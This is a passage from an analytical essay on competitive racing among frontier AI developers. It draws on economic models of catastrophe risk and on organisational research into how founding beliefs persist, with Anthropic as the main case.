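Nobody has measured *d*, but economists have modelled it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab in the model gets the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. As more labs join, that share shrinks and there are more rivals to take the prize from, so every lab races harder. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts.

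The third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and the fourth only 6, because by then every lab is already putting as much computing power into research as the model allows. If the inequality is applied to the jump from two labs to three, a newcomer that wins a third of the time would need a risk of its own below about 9%, compared with 53% for its rivals before it entered. The comparison is rough because in Gan's model a catastrophe can begin at any lab, but it suggests that the early entrants had more to justify than the later ones.

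Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that adding firms shifts an industry's resources from safety to speed. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even when each expects that building AGI will do the firm itself more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This incentive is enough to explain why executives both warn about AI and build it, without reference to a founding worldview.

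In the same model, an entrant can also help. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too, and a government project that put safety before speed could make the whole race safer. Gan is less hopeful about restraint by a single lab. In Gan's main scenario, rivals do not respond at all to a small slowdown and match only part of a large one. So *d* can be negative only if rivals believe the careful entrant will stay careful even when that loses it money, and if that belief changes what they do.

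### The race to the top

Anthropic's hope for a race to the top amounts to the claim that *d* is negative. Amodei writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and that detailed reports on risk can improve public oversight. His most specific example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

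The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices, and he is describing his own company's success. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates cite a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

Safety frameworks are better evidence, because outsiders can read them. Anthropic was the first to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the stricter safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) agrees that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resemble Anthropic's policy in structure. He adds that all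 three companies faced similar pressure from regulators and might have written similar documents without copying anyone.

The order of events counts partly against that reply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Regulation could still have influenced the frameworks if companies wrote them because they expected laws and wanted to shape them. Anthropic's example most likely affected the form and timing of its rivals' frameworks, but that doesn't show that it made their models safer.

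Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. This is the right comparison because *d* is the net result of both. He judged from the evidence up to May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster, though this is one writer's reading and not a measurement.

Critics press hardest on capabilities, charging that each safety-minded entrant sped up the field. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic induces its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to "the top". Amodei accepts part of the charge, saying that a leading company can pull others upward more forcefully but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, had complained that the statement did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or the strong incentives its founders and funders would have to accelerate.

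Anthropic once held back a commercially important release, the first Claude. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed it for about six months, partly because it was unsure whether it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began without Anthropic. The episode supports the premise that others would have gone ahead anyway, and it also shows that one company's restraint achieved little.

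Anthropic's effect on the field has probably grown since then. According to Dubach, it raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021 and $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. A small laboratory is unlikely to win the race or frighten its rivals, but both become more likely as it grows. Even if the inequality favoured entry in 2021, it has to be recalculated for the company as it is now.

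### Why the belief can confirm itself

"Others will build it anyway" can be true for each developer without being true for all of them together. If five companies each stay in the race because of the other four, each is right that its leaving would change little. But none of them has shown that AI would arrive just as fast if all five slowed down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when a firm's expectations about its rival matter. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because each firm has too much to lose. In between, racing and restraint are both stable. Each firm does best to do what it expects its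 rival to do, so either expectation is self-fulfilling.

Over that middle range, belief and competition both help explain a developer's conduct. The competitive pressure is real, but its form depends on what each side expects of the other. Founders who started out believing that nobody could stop the race would see their belief confirmed every year, and so would founders who started out believing it could be stopped, provided their rivals believed so too.

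Secrecy strengthens the argument that others will build it anyway. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous. The two results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, whereas firms that watch each other over time can answer restraint with restraint.

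*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little evidence from people. Players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and the risk grew with the share of unsafe choices. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Early habits and the opponent's moves also mattered, so a race could become dangerous even when the players were not especially inclined to take risks. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making at a company, but a self-confirming belief would produce the same pattern.

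The belief also affects who is in a position to test it. People who think abstaining would help do not found frontier developers, so the executives who discuss the race with one another are mostly those who decided to join it. Their reason for joining is equally a reason to stay. Five years after entering the race, Anthropic made the same argument in the February 2026 version of its scaling policy. In a passage Savine quotes in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, the company warned that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

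## How long do founding conditions mark a company?

Anthropic was five years old when it repeated its founders' argument for staying in the race. Whether five years of consistency is unusual depends on what happens at ordinary companies, which organisational researchers have studied since the 1960s. Most of their evidence comes from small technology firms, and none of it concerns beliefs about AI risk, but it gives a rough idea of how often a founder's plan survives and what tends to happen to companies that drop it.

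### From industries to companies

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe started this line of research in 1965, when he grouped American industries by the period in which they took shape and compared how they were staffed in the mid-twentieth century. Trades older than the factory, such as farming and retail, still relied heavily on family members and the self-employed. Industries that arose later, such as chemicals and air transport, had many more clerks and professionals. Each industry seemed to have kept the way of organising that was available when it began.

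Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an old form might last: it might still be the most efficient, people with an interest in it might defend it, or competition might be too weak to force a change. Only the second is close to what people usually mean by an imprint. A family can run a shop more easily than a chemical works in any century, so efficiency may explain part of the pattern he found. He compared industries, so we can't tell from his figures whether any single company kept its original form.

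Warren Boeker studied individual semiconductor producers in *Strategic change: The effects of founding and history* (1989) and concluded that both a company's first strategy and its later history affected how much it changed. *The nature, sources, and consequences of firm differences in the early history* looks more closely at four early entrants: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. They differed in their technical goals and in how well they combined research with manufacturing. The case studies trace these differences to each company's origins, whose effects lasted because the companies could not easily change.

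Eight of Shockley's researchers left to found Fairchild in 1957, much as Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. The two semiconductor companies behaved very differently, so a shared origin does not necessarily leave the same imprint. But there are only four cases, and the people who studied them knew how each company had turned out before looking for causes in its founding.

### The Stanford companies

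The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than about ten years old and had at least ten employees. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes a group of 173 companies from the study. The typical company was six years old when the researchers first visited in 1994 or 1995.

At each company, the researchers asked a founder whether he or she had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive whether he or she had one now. They sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the company, how it chose them, and how it coordinated their work. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) had already used similar interviews at 100 companies to study how founders' models shaped later personnel management.

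Thirty-six combinations were possible, but many answers fell into just five:

| Founder's model | What keeps people there | Whom the company hires | How it coordinates work | Companies founded on it | Still the same when interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit the culture | Peers and shared culture | 11 | 7 |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
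| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Peers and shared culture | 49 | 25 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the right skills | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Varies | Varies | Varies | 70 | 48 |

The counts come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which had answers from both the founder and the chief executive for 156 companies. The two answers fell in the same row for 94 companies, or 60%. That figure overstates how durable founders' models were. Two of the rows are so large that about 30% of companies would have matched even if the two answers were unrelated. A company could also swap one unclassified mixture for another and stay in the bottom row. This is probably why Hannan and colleagues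 elsewhere report that 49% of companies had changed, rather than the 40% implied by these counts.

If companies drop their founders' models at a steady rate, these figures imply that half do so within roughly six to eight years. The estimate is rough because nobody recorded when each change took place. The models also concern how a company treats its staff, and they may last for a longer or shorter time than a belief about technology.

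### What happened to companies that changed

In Baron and colleagues' data on 101 companies between 1991 and 1995, yearly staff turnover averaged 13%. Turnover was higher at companies that had changed more of the founder's model. In their simplest analysis, a company that had changed nothing would lose about 7% of its staff a year, and one that had changed all three parts of the model would lose about 21%.

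Their article gives a much smaller gap of 3.92 percentage points, but this seems to be a slip. The analysis predicts the square root of turnover, and the researchers squared the increase in that square root. Squaring the two predicted levels before subtracting gives a gap of about 14 points.

The extra departures came mainly from the longest-serving employees. Losing them matters for imprinting because they remember how the company used to work and can teach newcomers. Baron and colleagues calculated that 57% of an original group would remain after four years at 13% annual turnover, but just under 30% would remain at 26%. Companies with higher turnover also went on to perform worse.

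Some changes seemed to do more harm than others. Companies that moved towards bureaucracy or autocracy generally lost more people, while one that gave up bureaucracy for the engineering model lost fewer. The finding that a move from the star model to bureaucracy was especially disruptive also rests on a single company, so the detailed comparisons are weak.

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 companies until June 2001 and counted 28 failures, meaning companies that closed, vanished without trace or were sold after clearly failing. Among companies still operating at any given time, those that had changed the founder's model were about three times as likely to fail as those that had not. This estimate is imprecise because so few companies failed, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in risk to a ninefold one. Hiring a chief executive from outside did not by itself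 appreciably change the risk of failure.

Only eleven companies in the sample were founded on the commitment model, which builds a company around belonging and shared culture, and none of them failed. This is limited evidence for the model, because at the failure rate of the whole sample, a group of eleven would have no failures about one time in nine.

The researchers also tracked the share prices of 42 companies that went public during the study. The market value of those that had changed the founder's model under existing leadership grew about 5 percentage points a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues calculated that after three years, a company that kept its model would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that changed. That is hard to believe as a general rule, because the sample was small and the period included the dot-com boom and crash. Changing the model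 had no clear effect on whether a company went public.

Hannan and colleagues attribute the damage to what employees and outsiders expect of an organisation. They borrow the example of a university, which can change its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. The theory they build on treats an organisation's mission as one of the hardest things to change. By that reasoning, a developer could replace its products every few months while its founders' account of why it exists stayed the same. However, Hannan and colleagues tested this idea on employment, not on mission.

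Some companies may also have changed models because they were already in trouble, for example to keep their remaining staff when others were leaving. Baron and colleagues could not rule this out and called their findings suggestive, not definitive. The 2006 study is stronger on this point because the failures happened after the interviews, but a hidden problem could still have caused both the change and the failure. At some companies, the new model came with layoffs, changes of executives, or financial and legal turmoil. The link between changing the model and losing staff remained after controlling for these events.

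### Founding teams and former employers

A founder's plan is only one thing a company might carry forward. *Founding the Future* (Beckman and Burton, 2008) compares founding teams by the range of their members' experience and by whether the company began with a full set of management positions, such as heads of finance and marketing.

Teams with narrow experience had trouble adding new kinds of expertise. Companies that began with few management positions were less likely to develop a complete set later. Broadly experienced founding teams got venture capital sooner, and companies with fuller management structures went public sooner. These advantages held regardless of who was on the management team when the company reached those milestones.

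That last result is some of the better evidence for imprinting, because it separates how a company started from who runs it now. It does not show what caused the advantage, since a promising idea may attract both experienced founders and eager investors. If the pattern applies to AI, a developer founded almost entirely by machine-learning researchers might struggle to recruit people who know about fields such as diplomacy or arms control and give them real influence. Those people might be best placed to question the founders' assumptions about governments and rivals.

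Founding teams often change. A related study of more than 170 Silicon Valley start-ups, summarised by Stanford GSB (2007), found that a company was more likely to go public after it added senior managers and after a founder left. So a company can keep the benefits of a good founding team after some of its members leave.

A company's line of business seems to last longer than its people. Kauffman Fellows' *What Can Venture Capitalists Learn from Academics* describes research by Steven Kaplan and colleagues, who compared companies' early business plans with what the companies did after going public. Only one company in the first sample (2%) had changed its core business, and 7% had done so in a follow-up sample. Turnover among top managers was substantial. Half of the companies had stressed their managers' expertise in the first business plan, but only 16% still did so when they went public.

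These were successful companies, and many that failed may have tried another business first. Still, if almost every successful start-up stays in its original line of business, then the fact that OpenAI has built AI for eleven years is very little evidence of its founders' views on danger. Evidence of a lasting worldview has to come from choices that developers could make differently and still stay in business, such as how long to test a model before releasing it.

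Founders also bring habits from earlier jobs. *Cultural Spawning*, in *Organization Science*, concerns founders who carry a former employer's culture into their own start-up. This makes it harder to tell Anthropic's imprint from OpenAI's. A habit found at both companies could have passed from one to the other, or both could have picked it up separately because they hire from the same small group of researchers.

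### How imprints fade and build up

A founder's imprint can fade one part at a time. In *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996) examined how well founders' employment models suited their business strategies at 100 young technology companies. The two matched well at the start, but less well as the employment models changed. A company could therefore keep one part of its founder's plan after losing another that had supported it.

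Something similar could happen at an AI developer. Its founders might start with a plan to build advanced models and a set of limits on how to do it, each justified by the other. If the limits wear away while the building continues, the company will still look faithful to the plan to build, and anyone who checks only that will overestimate how much of the founders' worldview has survived.

Founding conditions can also help a company in ways its founders could not have had in mind. Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang studied American commercial banks in *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010). Some banks began in states that allowed them to open many branches, so they learned early how to manage scattered offices. When the law later let banks buy others more freely, that skill helped them run the banks they bought.

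*Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* compares imprints that develop after a company's early days to sediment, where each new layer covers the old one without removing it. OpenAI's history fits this image fairly well. People who joined at the start in 2015, after the turn to large-scale hardware in 2017, or after the Charter of 2018 each found a somewhat different organisation, and each group could reasonably consider its version the original.

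Layers make the theory more realistic but even harder to test, because a researcher would have to say in advance which layer should affect which decision. For example, if the 2018 layer still matters at OpenAI, staff who joined around that time should be more willing than later hires to support helping a rival that is close to building AGI safely.

### Doubts about the evidence

Two reviews tried to bring this research together. Marquis and András Tilcsik's 2013 review sorted it by what carries the imprint, from whole groups of organisations down to individual workers, and by whether the imprint came from economic conditions, institutions or particular people. Simsek, Fox and Heavey (2015) reviewed 119 studies in *What’s Past Is Prologue*. They warned that theory and evidence had become increasingly fragmented, blurring researchers' understanding of what imprints are, where they come from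 and how they work. Because the studies examined different things, they provide less support for any single claim than their number suggests.

Survivorship bias affects many of the samples. The Stanford researchers could study only companies that had survived long enough to be found and had reached ten employees, and fewer than half of those they approached took part. If start-ups that abandoned their founders' plans tended to fail early, the sample would overstate how often start-ups keep to those plans. The list of frontier AI developers has the same flaw, because it would omit a group that began with similar beliefs, changed its mind and stopped building.

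A founder's continued presence can also look like an imprint. In the turnover study, 57% of the companies still led by a founder had kept the founder's model intact, compared with 23% of those led by someone else. The 2006 figures are similar. Of the 60 companies that had hired a chief executive from outside, 18 (30%) still had the founder's model, compared with 63 (66%) of the 96 that had not.

Some of the 18 must have matched by coincidence, so the share of companies where the founder's model clearly outlasted insider leadership is smaller than 30%. But boards often hire an outsider because they want change, which would make founders' models look more fragile than they are. Much of the persistence in these companies therefore seems to have depended on who was in charge. Beckman and Burton's results suggest that some effects of founding last without the founders, but those effects concern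 a company's range of expertise and how quickly it raises money, which are quite different from its beliefs.

Sceptics also complain that researchers call something an imprint only after seeing that it has lasted. In hindsight, one can nearly always find an event in a company's early years that seems to explain its present state. The semiconductor case studies are open to this complaint. The Stanford project is less so, because its researchers asked every company the same questions and sorted the answers in the same way. But they relied on founders' memories, which may have changed to fit how things turned out.

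Baron and colleagues had one check on whether people were shaping their answers to fit the present. If they were, the current chief executives' models should have matched the company at the time of the interview better than the founders' remembered models. Instead, the founders' models predicted how many managers and administrators the company had at that time, while the current chief executives' models did not. Some founders also admitted that their first ideas had been naive. This evidence makes wholesale invention unlikely, though it cannot rule out smaller distortions. Altman's 2015 emails and Legg's 2011 answers are better evidence in this respect because they don't depend on memory.

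### What carries over to AI developers

Anthropic is five years old, about the age of the typical Stanford company at the first interview. OpenAI is eleven and DeepMind is sixteen. If the Stanford rate of change applied to them, the chance of a founder's model surviving would be better than even at Anthropic, somewhat worse than even at OpenAI, and between one in six and one in four at DeepMind. These figures stretch the data a long way, but they are a useful starting point. Five years of consistency at Anthropic is roughly what one would expect of an ordinary start-up. It would be more surprising if a founding belief still guided DeepMind after sixteen years and a sale to Google.

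The median company in the turnover study had about 40 employees, while OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands. Founders of a company with 40 employees can know everyone and often hire them personally. Even if all of a company's first 100 employees stayed, they would make up only 2% of a staff of 5,000. An imprint can last through such growth only if hiring, training and written rules pass it on to people who never worked closely with the founders. The Stanford studies provide little evidence on whether that works at such a scale.

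Altman still leads OpenAI and Amodei still leads Anthropic, so any consistency between their founding beliefs and their companies' conduct could come from their continued leadership, as it may have at many of the Stanford companies. Google DeepMind offers a cleaner comparison now that Hassabis no longer runs it day to day, although his successor's first decisions will partly reflect plans Hassabis left behind.

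The most useful finding for AI may be that long-serving staff are the most likely to leave when a company changes the terms they joined under. The departure of Amodei's group from OpenAI looks like an example. Such departures weaken the old imprint at the company that changed and can carry it into a new one.

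## What makes a founding belief hard to revise?

Of the 81 Stanford companies that still had the founder's model, 63 had not had an outsider take over as chief executive. This does not explain why the insiders had not changed their minds. Founders read the same news and research as everyone else, and some of it should count against their beliefs. Organisational researchers have found several ways people can keep a belief despite such evidence, and one way a company can keep a strategy after the belief behind it is gone.

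### How a small bias can protect a strategy

In a hypothetical example, a founder is 90% sure that racing is right, which means odds of 9 to 1. He then learns of two independent pieces of evidence, each of which favours the opposite view by 5 to 1. Together they favour it by 25 to 1, which changes his odds to 9 to 25, so his belief should fall to about 26%.

Suppose the founder counts the evidence at only half weight. His odds are then divided by 5, the square root of 25, and fall to 9 to 5, so he is still about 64% sure. His confidence has dropped a lot and he may feel quite open-minded, but if he races whenever he thinks racing is more likely right than wrong, he keeps racing.

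| Weight he gives the evidence | Belief that racing is right | Does he keep racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 26% | No |
| Three quarters | 45% | No |
| Half | 64% | Yes |
| One quarter | 80% | Yes |
| None | 90% | Yes |

The strategy survives at any weight below about 68%.

Giving evidence half weight is sometimes correct. If the second piece of evidence only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same experiment, the true ratio is 5 to 1 and the founder is right to stop at 64%. An outsider can't easily tell whether the founder is stubborn or has noticed the repetition.

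Whether a founder should race at 64% confidence also depends on the stakes. If racing wrongly would do three times as much harm as holding back wrongly, he should race only if he is more than 75% sure. A founder who never asks how sure he needs to be can therefore keep a strategy he should drop.

### Hiring people who already agree

Founders often discuss new evidence with people they hired. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations become uniform in three steps. People apply to places whose aims they like, those places pick applicants who fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. He called these steps attraction, selection and attrition. The founder's aims set the direction because they determine who joins first. Schneider warned that an organisation could become so uniform that it failed to adapt when its surroundings changed.

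Schneider and three colleagues tested the idea in 1998 with personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation resembled one another. But the data came from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which many psychologists distrust, and a single round of testing could not show whether the managers were alike when they arrived or grew alike later.

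Anthropic openly selects employees for their beliefs. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Every candidate has a culture interview. One told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The Washington Post found that even back-office recruits had a culture interview. In extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a hiring manager describes it as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

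The founders also attracted some recruits themselves. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls leaning towards an offer from OpenAI until an Anthropic co-founder took him aside. Vendrov said the government would do nothing about AI until it was too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov thinks he decided to join at that moment. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had.

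This screening may no longer work well. Mills reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Nolan puts the staff at more than 5,000. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, about half the staff arrived in 2026.

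The best evidence of what these people expect from AI is Anthropic's own survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared the company's staff with US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

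Either selection or experience could produce a gap like this. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults. The researchers point to different experience of AI, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey. The staff may also be right. When the pollsters asked a new sample of US adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

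The comparison also has technical weaknesses. As 박정환 explains, the researchers weighted the 10,980 adults to match the population but did not weight the 1,334 staff. Only the adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. More importantly, the survey covered AI's abilities and economic effects, not whether Anthropic should be racing. Someone can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still conclude that everyone should slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, presumably had much the same experience of AI as the colleagues who stayed.

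Anthropic could separate the effects of selection from those of experience by asking new employees these questions on their first day and again a year later. Surveying AI staff at Meta, whose founder once called fears of AI farfetched, would also help.

Staff who share the founder's views can undo a revision he has already made. Suppose the founder in the example gives the evidence full weight and his belief drops to 26%. Two trusted colleagues then tell him he was right before. If he counts each opinion as independent evidence of 2 to 1 in favour of racing, his belief climbs back to 59%. But if he hired them because they agreed with him, their agreement is almost no evidence that he was right.

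### The managers' picture of the business

Polaroid failed to profit from digital imaging, which replaced its main product, even though it had the technology. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti traced the reasons in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). The company, founded by Edwin Land in 1937, made most of its money on instant film, not cameras. It began serious work on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, and by 1989 it was spending about two fifths of its research budget on digital imaging. Its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but Polaroid didn't sell one until 1996, when dozens of other companies were already in the market.

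Tripsas and Gavetti attribute the delay to senior managers, who were willing to fund new technology but believed that customers wanted a physical print and that the profit had to come from something like film. A camera without film therefore made no business sense to them. Land had given up control by the early 1980s, so these beliefs outlasted his control by more than a decade. This is only one case, though, and Tripsas and Gavetti already knew the outcome when they studied it.

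At Anthropic, the corresponding belief is that both safety and revenue depend on having a frontier model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Staff who share this belief can argue about how to develop AI responsibly, but a proposal not to develop it at all would seem as odd as a camera without film did at Polaroid.

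OpenAI's founders quickly changed their minds about the importance of hardware, but that change helped them pursue the goal they already had. Polaroid's managers similarly accepted new technology and resisted only a new idea of what the company was for.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders discount outside views. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, reports that Amodei seldom listens to people outside his inner circle. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, like those Microsoft and Facebook had once run, Amodei refused on the spot, saying the questions were more existential this time. But this was advice about marketing, so his refusal is weak evidence of how he would treat a finding that his strategy was making AI more dangerous.

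### When the plan is part of who the founder is

Founders differ in how far they treat their first plan as a guess. In *Start-up Inertia versus Flexibility* (2020), Tiona Zuzul and Mary Tripsas compared four founder-led companies trying to create an air-taxi industry, in which small aircraft would carry passengers on demand. Two had founders who saw themselves as revolutionaries, and these companies kept to their original strategies as conditions changed. The founders of the other two saw themselves as discoverers of what might work, and their companies adapted.

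A revolutionary tends to announce his vision early and build the company around it. If he later changes the plan, he has to admit to employees, investors and himself that he is not quite the person he said he was. A discoverer who changes course is doing what he said he would do. However, Zuzul and Tripsas studied only four companies, so they could not rule out that other differences between the companies explained the pattern.

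Amodei sounds like both kinds of founder. Like a discoverer, he told TIME that learning what the dangers are is an empirical question. But in the profile that 凤凰网 translated, one investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. He estimates that he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*), including a talk to all staff twice a month.

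A former employee described the resulting self-image to The Washington Post (quoted on Slashdot) as "we're going to be the responsible ones". On this view, it is acceptable for Anthropic to gather more power because it does so responsibly. People who think this way can treat evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous as another reason for Anthropic to build it, because they want the responsible company to be ahead. An outsider might see the same evidence as a reason for Anthropic not to build it.

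Amodei has, however, been willing to change his numbers. In a 2022 memo, which The Washington Post found in court records, he put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20% to 30%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was giving a range of 10% to 25% for the chance that AI destroys humanity. The two estimates may describe slightly different events, so the fall may not be real. Neither estimate shows whether he would give up the belief that Anthropic should be among the builders.

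### Putting in more after a failure

Barry Staw's 1976 paper, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, is the classic study of escalation of commitment. Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial executive. Some first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked how much of a further $20 million it should get.

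Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million. Failure had much less effect on students who had not picked the division themselves. Those who had picked it seem to have given the extra money mainly to prove themselves right.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012), a meta-analysis of the later research, found that people tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already spent more on it. Much of this research used invented companies and imaginary money, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a boardroom.

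Founders are like the students who made the first choice, and a manager who inherits a strategy should find it easier to drop than a founder would. At Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu therefore has less to defend than Hassabis had. Escalation explains little at Anthropic so far, though. The business is growing, and Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had little past spending to justify.

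A company can also succeed as a business while failing at what its founders set out to do. If Anthropic's presence has made the race more dangerous, the founders' bet is failing, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Revenue is easy to measure, and the founders can look at it and reasonably feel that things are going well. This makes escalation of commitment hard to diagnose, because researchers and founders would first have to agree that there was a failure.

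### Growing to fit one environment

Robert Burgelman's *Strategy as Vector and the Inertia of Coevolutionary Lock-in* (2002) examines Intel under Andy Grove, its chief executive from 1987 to 1998. Intel had recently left the memory chip business, and Grove focused the whole company on processors for personal computers. PC makers designed their machines around Intel's chips, and its annual revenue rose from about $2 billion to about $26 billion. Each success gave Intel another reason to invest in the same market. Its attempts to build new businesses outside that market struggled.

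Burgelman called Intel's dependence on the personal computer market co-evolutionary lock-in, because the company and the market had developed to suit each other. Lock-in can happen even when a leader's belief is correct. Grove was right about personal computers for years, and that success left Intel less able to do anything else.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power could have a similar effect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), citing an amended filing of 10 November, reports that Anthropic owes $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion, payments average nearly $120 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

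Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. That is slightly less than the first year's bill for these contracts alone, so the company has to grow to pay for what it has ordered. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

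These contracts do not directly oblige Anthropic to train stronger models, since it could use the computers to serve customers or do safety research. But if customers can leave whenever a rival offers something better, a developer that stopped improving its models would risk losing the revenue it needs to pay its suppliers. The founders began with a belief that they had to stay near the frontier, and the contracts have added a financial reason to do so, because Anthropic would still owe the money even if Amodei decided that racing was wrong.

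The lock-in is far from complete. An earlier version of the filing listed $895.4 billion in commitments, of which $213.8 billion were conditional or could be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic may therefore be able to escape about a quarter of the total. The $131 billion it already had, before the proceeds of its share sale, would also cover roughly the first year and a half of these bills without any revenue. It could afford to hold back a new model for several months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to pay for unless its rivals paused too and its customers had no better alternative.

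The contracts are little evidence of whether the belief or the competition came first, because a company that wanted only to keep up with OpenAI would have needed similar ones. They will also make the question harder to answer from now on, because they give Anthropic a reason to continue regardless of what its leaders believe.

### The case for persistence

A company is no wiser for dropping its convictions under pressure, because pressure is not evidence against them. A customer who threatens to cancel a contract, for example, gives the company a reason to worry about money but doesn't show that its view of AI was wrong.

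Anthropic faced this kind of pressure in 2026. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic kept its limits and went to court, where a district judge ruled largely in its favor in August and an appeals panel ruled against it in September.

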